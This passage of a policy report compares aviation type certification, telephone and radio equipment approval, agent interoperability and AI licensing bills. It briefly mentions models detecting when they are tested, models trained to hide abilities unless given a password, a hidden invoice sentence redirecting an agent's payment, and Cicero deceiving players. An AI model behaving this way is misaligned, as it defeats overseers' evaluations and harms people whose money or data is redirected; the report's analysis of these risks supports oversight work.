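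The FAA has relied more on flexibility. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and favors starting with low-risk uses. Its guidance on system failures, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A manufacturer can therefore propose its own way to show that a learned component is safe, and the FAA can add special conditions. This lets the FAA approve some products before a general standard exists, but each company has to negotiate the details.

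### A type certificate for a frontier model

*Certified Safe*, written by the Harvard undergraduate Cole Salvador, applies the FAA's aircraft certification process to frontier models almost step by step. It describes a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, that would certify models and leave the products built on them to other rules.

A developer first discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much training compute it expects to use. Above 10²⁶ operations, it needs authorization before it starts training, because someone could steal a dangerous model before release. It has to describe the model, training schedule, safety measures and data center security, and predict what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints during training. The developer risks a halt if it underestimates the model's capabilities, but overestimating them means paying for unnecessary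 precautions.

During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint and compares the results with its predictions. If the model far exceeds those predictions, the agency can demand tighter security or pause the run. An extreme case would be a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

The agency and the developer use the same months to write the certification basis and a plan of experiments. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, and together they should cover everything that matters. One requirement might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. If a checkpoint suggests that the finished model will browse the web on its own, a special condition might require it to obey the files that websites use to mark content off limits to automated visitors.

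Writing the certification basis this late saves time but makes it less credible than in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer knows most of its requirements when it applies, although the FAA can amend special conditions as the design develops. Under the AI scheme, the developer and the agency would negotiate the requirements as the model's scores came in, after a great deal of money had been spent, and might be tempted to fit the requirements to the scores. Drug regulators fix endpoints in advance to avoid this kind of temptation. The agency could reduce it by fixing the general requirements before training and leaving only special conditions for later.

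After training, the developer runs the experiments and tries to draw out the worst behavior users could get from the model. It then submits a structured argument linking the results to each requirement. The agency gets full access to the weights, repeats a secret selection of the experiments and can add its own tests. If the model fails, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a narrower setting.

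A developer that obtains a certificate receives instructions for continued safety and a deployment card, which lists the conditions under which it may release the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The developer must periodically retest the model with the latest methods for drawing out its abilities, report incidents, and tell the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem. The agency can inspect the developer, fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

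### Five problems, two years later

*Certified Safe* grades a dozen difficulties with the scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme will not work without a lot more research. None of the five has been resolved since 2024, but some are more serious than others.

The hardest part of applying aircraft certification to AI is probably writing the certification basis, the set of requirements fixed before testing. The FAA knows to require a way into a locked cockpit because it can imagine both pilots losing consciousness. Nobody can list the harms of frontier AI as confidently, and regulators may assume that nothing much worse than past harms can happen. Even a good list could miss dangers that arise only in combination. A model could also meet every one of a set of very specific requirements and still be unsafe. The scheme would therefore start with broad principles, although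 these are harder to test.

How to show compliance is also an unsolved problem. Researchers have built many more evaluations since 2024, but in 2025 both Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

A third problem is that a developer might certify one model and release another, or secretly use an uncertified one internally. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and the scheme collapsed after an employee ignored instructions and told regulators. Developers can similarly train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. A 2025 California law protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers should help, but outsiders still have no reliable way to check which model a company is running on its own computers.

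The compute trigger is easier to fix because an agency can revise the number, though it will have to do so often. The report projects that training a model with the abilities implied by the 2024 threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, will cost about $1 million by 2028. That projection is in tension with the report's view that the number of firms to regulate is only a "shallow" problem.

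The last is delay, which is mostly a matter of what a country will accept. The scheme tries to save time by doing the paperwork during training, but it assumes a new generation of models every one to two years, and developers now release new versions much more often. If each version needed substantial retesting, the agency would have to be very fast or very selective, and the slow progress of ED-324 gives little reason to expect speed.

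### What keeps airliners from crashing

The case for copying the FAA rests heavily on its results. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than 10 million flights a year. The count for passenger flights by US airlines is now at least 66, because an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on January 29, 2025, killing all 64 people on the jet and three soldiers. The count excludes crashes of cargo planes and the 346 people who died on two foreign airlines' Boeing 737 MAX jets, a model the FAA had certified.

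The Washington collision is little evidence against type certification, because structural failure didn't cause it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, mainly blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path and for failing to act on warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. The preceding years without such an accident are likewise only weak evidence for certification, because safety also depends on controllers, pilots and mechanics.

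Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that between 2018 and 2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety record were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as passengers in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, certified to very similar standards, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in how airlines and governments run aviation.

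Aircraft certification is partly a way to build the lessons of accident investigations into new designs. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground. After a midair collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required collision-avoidance equipment. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, is independent of the FAA, and its conclusions are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, so companies and crews have less reason to keep quiet. The AI scheme includes an incident database but no independent investigation board, so the agency that approved a model could end up investigating its own decision.

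In 1994 Congress shielded the makers of small airplanes from most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14%, apparently because owners flew more cautiously and retired old airplanes. Their study concerns private flying, and airlines may respond differently, but it gives little support to the idea that lawsuits against manufacturers explain aviation's safety.

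Slow design change probably helps aircraft safety a lot. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and its successors still share parts of its design, so engineers have had decades to find rare faults and correct them across the fleet. An AI developer may replace a model within a year, so by the time investigators understand how it failed, most users may have moved to a successor that fails in different ways.

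## Approval to connect: telephone and radio equipment, and interoperability of AI systems

The US rules for connecting a telephone mostly protect everyone else on the network, whereas the FDA and the FAA mainly protect the people who take a drug or board an airplane. A phone with poor sound quality can therefore still pass. These narrow tests helped turn a monopoly into an open market. AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as email and payment systems, now connect to shared systems too, and the owners of those systems have to decide which agents to allow.

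### How outside telephones got onto the network

For decades AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece. In 1956 an appeals court ruled that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T rewrote its terms but still banned devices that linked its network to other communications systems.

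The Carterfone, sold by Thomas Carter's company in Dallas, linked telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, and the device passed the sound to the radio and switched on the transmitter when the caller spoke. It had no electrical connection to the telephone line. The company had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966. AT&T warned customers that they could be penalized for using the device, Carter sued, and the courts sent the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

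AT&T argued that it had to control every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It also expected outside suppliers to resist any improvement that made their equipment obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. It allowed telephone companies to block harmful devices, set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed. But they could not ban harmless devices too, especially while approving their own.

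The FCC let AT&T write the replacement rules, and AT&T kept much of its control. From January 1969 customers could attach their own equipment, but a direct electrical connection had to go through a device from the telephone company. AT&T also remained the only supplier of dialing equipment, including the ordinary telephone. The FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let these terms take effect without approving them. Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He warned that reformers often lose their victories "in the dark backrooms of practical implementation", and objected to settling the remaining disputes in informal meetings where ordinary subscribers had no voice.

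The new terms included proper technical limits, which any competent manufacturer could check with a meter. Average signal power at the telephone exchange could not exceed about 0.06 milliwatts over any three seconds. A device also could not send a signal solely between 2,450 and 2,750 hertz, because the network used a 2,600 hertz tone to mark a long-distance line as free. The compulsory AT&T device was a bigger obstacle, because customers had to pay for it even if their own equipment was harmless.

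The FCC ended that requirement with a registration program, Part 68 of its rules, adopted in 1975 and 1976. A manufacturer registered each model once, after showing that it met the technical specifications, and customers could then plug it in directly. The telephone companies also had to register their models, although the FCC exempted almost all of their existing equipment. After the companies complained about the cost, the FCC simplified the program, a change that saved $250 million by the companies' own figures.

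They still went to court, along with several state regulators. They argued that equipment charges subsidized home telephone service, so losing that income would raise household bills. The Fourth Circuit upheld the program in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The court pointed out that the companies had always said they priced the connecting devices at cost, so they could hardly lose money by no longer supplying them. One judge dissented, warning that home subscribers might end up paying anyway.

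### A short definition of harm

Part 68 defines harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the telephone company's equipment, malfunction of its billing equipment, or worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call. Separate rules cover hearing aid compatibility and volume control, but otherwise the buyer bears the risk of a poor product.

The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. Industry standards bodies now write the criteria, a private council publishes them, and the FCC hears appeals. The FCC explained in 2002 that the standards bodies must include both equipment makers and network operators, which makes it harder for either side to write the criteria to suit itself. Operators must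 let a product connect once a private certification body has certified it or its manufacturer has declared that it complies.

That last duty matters as much as the test, because without it manufacturers would still need the operators' permission to connect a phone that had passed, as Carter did. Part 68 remains in force, and the FCC's *Part 68* (2026) credits it with lower prices and a "vibrant, competitive market". The agency is judging its own work, and the breakup of AT&T in 1984 also helped competition. Still, by 2000 the FCC was confident enough in the tests to stop approving telephone equipment itself.

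### Radio approval depends on how good the test is

Radio devices share the airwaves, so a badly made device can interfere with others nearby. The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two ways to get permission to sell a radio device in the United States.

| | Certification | Supplier's declaration of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An accredited laboratory that the FCC recognizes | The maker or any laboratory that keeps proper records |
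| Who decides | A private certification body, which reviews the results | The maker or another responsible party, such as the importer |
| What the public can see | An entry in an FCC database | A statement that comes with the product |

The FCC's *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2013) explains how the agency chooses between certification and a declaration. It usually requires certification for equipment that is more likely to cause interference, such as mobile phones, or that uses new technology without a settled test method. A declaration is enough for low-risk equipment with a good record and a clear test method, such as personal computers. (The declaration had two versions in 2013, which the FCC later merged.) Once a type of product has a good record, the FCC can move it to the easier procedure, as it did with some equipment in 1998.

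In radio regulation, an immature test is a reason for more outside review, though this works only if the private laboratories are honest. Radio regulation therefore does not support the common argument that AI testing is too immature for outside review. The comparison has limits, because even a new kind of radio has a frequency and power level that an engineer can measure.

An update to a certified radio needs a new FCC review if it affects the properties that the original tests covered. Manufacturers can make some changes without telling the FCC, but they must first file test results if new software would change a software-defined radio's frequency range, type of signal or maximum power beyond what the FCC approved.

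A phone with FCC certification may still work badly on a particular network, so many mobile operators also require certification from the Global Certification Forum or, in North America, PTCRB. In the laboratory, a simulator replaces the base station and sends the phone scripted messages. Testers check that the phone registers, takes a call, moves from one cell to another and recovers after losing the signal. The Global Certification Forum also requires trials on live networks, and operators can add their own tests.

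These tests catch faults that the FCC doesn't look for, but they also give the operators power over the market. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in 2022, it allowed 4G calls only from phones on its own list, which left out some models that could make such calls on other networks. Operators have good reason to care whether a phone can reach emergency services, but AT&T also sells phones, so it could benefit from excluding models sold elsewhere.

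### Health records software

The US health department has run a certification program for electronic health records since 2010. Selling uncertified software is legal, but hospitals and many doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so most vendors effectively have to get their software certified. The software must be able to export patient records and answer requests in a standard format. Testers use an automated tool that sends requests and checks the replies.

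Publishing a test also makes cheating easier. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle US government claims, including that it had rigged this certification. According to the government, the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company had typed in only the 16 codes used in the test.

Certified software can also exchange data correctly and still give poor advice. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues studied a model from Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records software, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model read the records without trouble but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

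In January 2024 the department published a rule that added transparency duties for predictive tools like this one. From 2025, a vendor that supplied one with certified software had to give users 31 kinds of information about it, including its intended use, its training data and how well it had performed in tests. The rule set no minimum accuracy. In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish these "model card" duties, along with more than half of its certification criteria, to reduce the burden on developers. The duties were still in force at the start of 2026.

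### What agent protocols standardize

Agents, like hospitals, need a standard way to connect because it reduces the number of connectors developers have to write. Connecting 10 models to 50 tools takes 500 connectors if each pair needs its own. With a shared protocol, it takes about 60, one for each model and each tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, does this for tools. A tool's owner runs a program that lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. When the model outputs a request to use the tool, the application that uses the model can pass the request on or block it. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets one agent send another a task, follow its progress and collect the result. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its abilities.

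*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this guarantees little. An agent can learn from a tool's description how to use it, but not whether a particular use is authorized or safe. A2A also lets agents hide their plans and tools from each other. Companies like this because it protects their methods, but it makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and decide who is liable. The paper adds that nobody has settled how to validate Agent Cards at scale.

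Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. It instructs the bank to pay a supplier $4,000, and the bank pays, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sends a second instruction, and the supplier receives a total of $8,000. Both instructions are correctly formatted, so they would pass a test of syntax. To test behavior, the bank could deliberately withhold a confirmation and see whether the agent checks that the first payment went through before trying again. Engineers could write hundreds of similar tests for expired permissions, spending limits and canceled orders, much as phone testers write tests for dropped signals.

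An invoice could contain a hidden sentence telling the agent to send the money to a different account. Attackers can word that sentence in endless ways, so no list of tests covers them all. Even for one kind of attack, 300 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. If it processed 10,000 such invoices a day, it could still make nearly 100 wrong payments daily. Attackers would also concentrate on whatever wording worked.

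### Approving an agent for a shared system

Interoperability approval for an agent would have to cover its actions as well as its messages. The owner of the system it connects to would need to provide a realistic copy for testing, publish the tests, and state which actions the approval allows. A bank would test that the agent does not duplicate payments or exceed spending limits. A hospital would check that it picks the right patient, uses the right units and cannot open records that its user may not see. A tax office would want proof that the taxpayer had authorized the agent to file. The approval would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and changing any of them could mean repeating some of the tests.

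The owner would also need to know which agent is connecting and who is responsible for it. In August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government had no unified system for them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also taken up the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October. A verified identity lets a bank trace a bad payment and shut out the agent that made it, but it makes bad payments less likely only by giving the agent's owner a reason to be careful.

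NIST's broader program is voluntary. On its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page, NIST promises "voluntary guidelines". *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (NIST, February 2026) sets out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The NIST center in charge has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026).

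There is also no equivalent for AI agents of the council that publishes telephone criteria, which gives manufacturers one place to look for the tests. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists two web and internet standards bodies, six other organizations and various industry groups working on parts of the problem. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the two standards bodies than one might expect.

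Few people have proposed making any of this a legal condition of release. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It studies telecommunications as a precedent, and the third phase of its roadmap for standards bodies would establish certification as a "unifying layer". But it mainly addresses fragmented rules and standards, and a roadmap for standards bodies can't keep a product off the market.

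A legal condition on connecting an AI agent to a particular system would be easier to justify than a general condition on releasing the agent, because a bank can describe the harms it fears at its own interface, while the developer of a general-purpose agent can't list every system the agent will connect to. An agent that failed the bank's test could still be sold for other uses.

### The owner of the network as gatekeeper

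Private companies already set conditions of this kind. Mastercard requires AI agents to register and pass verification before they can pay through its Agent Pay program. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent was shopping on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser and created security risks, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. Both could be right, because a store has good reason to want agents to identify themselves and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect.

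Drawing on Carterfone, a regulator could separate the two motives by requiring the owner of an important system to publish a technical test, apply it to its own agents, and connect any agent that passes. The European Union has begun to impose something like this duty to connect. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own assistant uses.

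The word "technical" is the weak point of this remedy. Part 68 could be narrow because the four harms were easy to define and mostly easy to measure with instruments. If a bank had to accept every agent that passed its published tests, it might have to accept one that hidden instructions could easily fool. But letting it reject agents on broader safety grounds would restore the discretion that AT&T abused. It would help to have an independent body hear appeals, as the FCC still does for telephones, but that body would need experts who understand agents.

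### When everything connects, failures travel

On January 15, 1990, a switch in AT&T's long-distance network developed a fault and restarted itself. When it returned to service, the messages it sent triggered a software bug in neighboring switches, which then restarted and sent the same kind of messages. All 114 switches ran the same software. About half of the calls on the network failed for nine hours, although the switches were communicating in the format their designers intended.

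Agents can spread harm in a similar way. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a free MCP connector for sending email had begun secretly copying every message to an outsider. The connector had worked normally through 15 earlier versions, and it still followed the protocol. Without a common standard, its author would have had to build a separate malicious connector for each kind of agent.

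The ability to disconnect is an essential part of the approval. Under Part 68, a telephone company may temporarily cut off a customer whose equipment is harming the network or is about to. That works when one type of answering machine is faulty. But if most of the agents in a payment system run on two or three AI models, a fault in one could force the operator either to leave it connected or to cut off a large share of its customers at once.

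## Which AI systems would need permission: licensing proposals since 2023

Licensing proposals since 2023 mostly target a handful of frontier models. Drug law covers every new drug and aircraft law covers every new airplane design, but an AI license can't cover every new model, because developers have published more than two million on Hugging Face alone and most of them are harmless. The proposals differ on how to identify frontier models and what a developer should have to show to get a license.

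### The licensing wave of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance.

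Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, also asked senators for a licensing regime that year. Anderljung and colleagues quote him calling for limits on tools "above a certain size with a certain level of capability". Developers would have to guarantee the security of such models before deploying them and could not share them freely, which would rule out publishing the weights. Neither man gave a numerical threshold for requiring a license.

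Under the more detailed proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, a developer would have to show that its model met a set of safety standards to get a deployment license, and would have to keep meeting them. A development license could require the developer to secure its computers against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. They point out that US law already requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and that laboratories must register and pass security checks to hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. The laboratory rule is the closer precedent, because a dangerous germ is a risk as soon as someone possesses it, whether or not anyone sells it.

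The paper did not call for licensing the models of 2023, saying this might be an excessive burden. It also warned that licenses could concentrate power in the companies holding them. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would probably have been among the first license holders. Many critics suspected Altman of wanting to shut out competitors. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", so OpenAI can't have seen licensing only as an advantage. By September 2026 he was again among the executives calling for more government oversight, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

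In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a licensing law. It called for an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The license would therefore depend more on a company's practices than on any one model's performance. The senators never turned the framework into a bill.

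### Three bills in Congress

At least three later bills would have required federal approval for frontier models. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 that December. Hawley and Blumenthal followed with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

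| Proposal | What needs permission | Trigger | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Wide release of a model, and possibly its development | Possible dangerous capabilities, perhaps estimated from training compute | Compliance with safety standards, still to be written | A licensing authority |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | The company's work on covered models | General-purpose models like GPT-4, or high-risk uses | Programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | An independent oversight body |
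| Romney bill, 2024 | Release of a model | More than 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking | Enough protection against weapons and cyber risks | An under secretary of commerce |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release of a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Taking part in government tests and handing over materials | The Energy Department runs the tests but can't fail a model |
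| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Building or selling advanced AI, and each public release | 10²⁵ operations or more | Rules that a new department would write | The Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The Romney bill came closest to approval regulation. The developer would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, and the office, if it chose to review the model, would have 90 days to do so. The office would compare the model's risks with what a person could do without a frontier model covered by the bill. As smaller models outside the bill improved, they would raise this baseline, so a new frontier model would appear to add less danger. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

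The 2025 bill has harsher penalties but weaker conditions for release. A developer that released a covered model without taking part in the tests would pay at least $1 million a day, and the Energy Department could demand the training data, code and weights. But the bill sets no pass mark for the tests. If they showed that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, the department would report this, and the developer could still release the model without breaking this law. The department would also have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, possibly including licenses.

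The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, supports the bill because the government would learn about the most advanced systems before their release (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). Daniel Ho of Stanford University has cautioned that testing before release is not enough and should be combined with reports of harm afterwards (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

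### A ban with a license behind it

The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that either outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks or is able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Work on advanced AI would stop immediately and resume only when the new department had its staff and rules in place. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

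A separate provision could make the charter almost irrelevant for the leading developers. The bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, including for internal use. The traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If the sponsors are right, the best current models would be illegal before their developers could apply for approval.

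Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes most regulation, but this objection relies on the sponsors' own description. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, partly answer it in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, where they say the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might be able to train a model not to resist being shut down, but it is harder to see how a model could lose the ability to speed up AI research and remain a good programmer.

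Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. In November 2026, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. That bill would presumably apply to a kind of research, so its drafters would have to decide how much help from AI to allow. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

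### California and New York choose publication

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have let developers judge that risk themselves without requiring a license, and the state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law.

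Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but much lighter duties, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require any official to approve the model or the framework.

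New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that modeled it on SB 53 and removed the ban. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers must also, in effect, register with the state, because they have to keep information about their ownership and business on file with it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

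CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing company practice became law. Legislators dropped mandatory outside audits from RAISE after fierce opposition. California legislators added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed them. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. But industry pressure has not kept outside audits out of every bill, since SB 315, which Illinois legislators passed in 2026, requires them.

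Licensing would also have required a state agency with enough experts to judge frontier models, which a publication requirement does not. Federal pressure matters too, but it explains less about how legislators first wrote these laws. President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court in December 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53 and the New York legislature had passed RAISE.

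The federal government has not created a licensing requirement. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review in 2026. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would adopt many of the state transparency duties and block state laws on model development for three years. Jay Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, has also introduced *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI.

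### India's two-week permission rule

On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

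The advisory did not specify a test, an application procedure or a deadline for a decision. Startup founders protested, and the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry issued a new version that dropped the requirement but still asked companies to label unreliable models.

The rule's trigger would have caused problems even with a better procedure. Every AI model is unreliable at something, so the rule could have covered all of them. If officials had instead relied on developers' accounts of their own models, a company could have avoided the rule by declaring its testing finished.

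### The 10²⁶ line

Training compute is much easier to determine. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

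This puts it below the 10²⁶ threshold but well above the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, although much smaller models now outperform it. Compute suits a development license, as in the *Certified Safe* scheme, because a developer can do this calculation before training. Anderljung and colleagues add that a developer that can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply.

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations could wrongly cover a very large weather model. The 2025 bill covers any AI system above the threshold, so the developer of such a model would have to take part in tests for scheming and weapons risks. The Romney bill would exclude the model because it is neither general-purpose nor designed for one of the listed fields.

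A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations can miss highly capable systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. But R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best available models, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek achieved this with further training that rewarded correct answers, after which the model produced long chains of reasoning before answering.

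Extra computation at run time can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of independent attempts, and the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. None of this computation counts toward the training total. SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not repeated attempts by users.

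A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower the threshold as models improved on standard tests. Under the 2025 bill, by contrast, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, which could take years.

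The consequences of covering a harmless model by mistake depend on what the law requires. A harmless model above the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2025 bill would have to be tested, while one above the Sanders-Casar threshold would have to wait until an entire government department was ready.

### Money, capability and field of use

Legislators often add a spending or revenue threshold to spare small companies. By itself, a spending threshold of $100 million, the figure in SB 1047, would still cover GPT-4, which Altman said cost more than that to train, even though far cheaper models have since surpassed it. A revenue threshold can miss a rich company that sells nothing. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had no product. If such a company trained the world's most capable model, it would be exempt from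 the frontier duties in the Great American AI Act, which apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. SB 53 would still require it to publish a report when it released the model.

A capability trigger is closer to what legislators worry about, but broad wording can cover systems they did not mean to regulate. In 2022 Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often betray each other. Cicero sometimes misled its human opponents, so a ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover it if read literally.

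Capability tests also miss abilities that nobody has yet learned to bring out. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems. A regulator who had tested the model before this technique was known would have badly underestimated its ability. Developers also can't test a model before training it, so a capability trigger for a development license would have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

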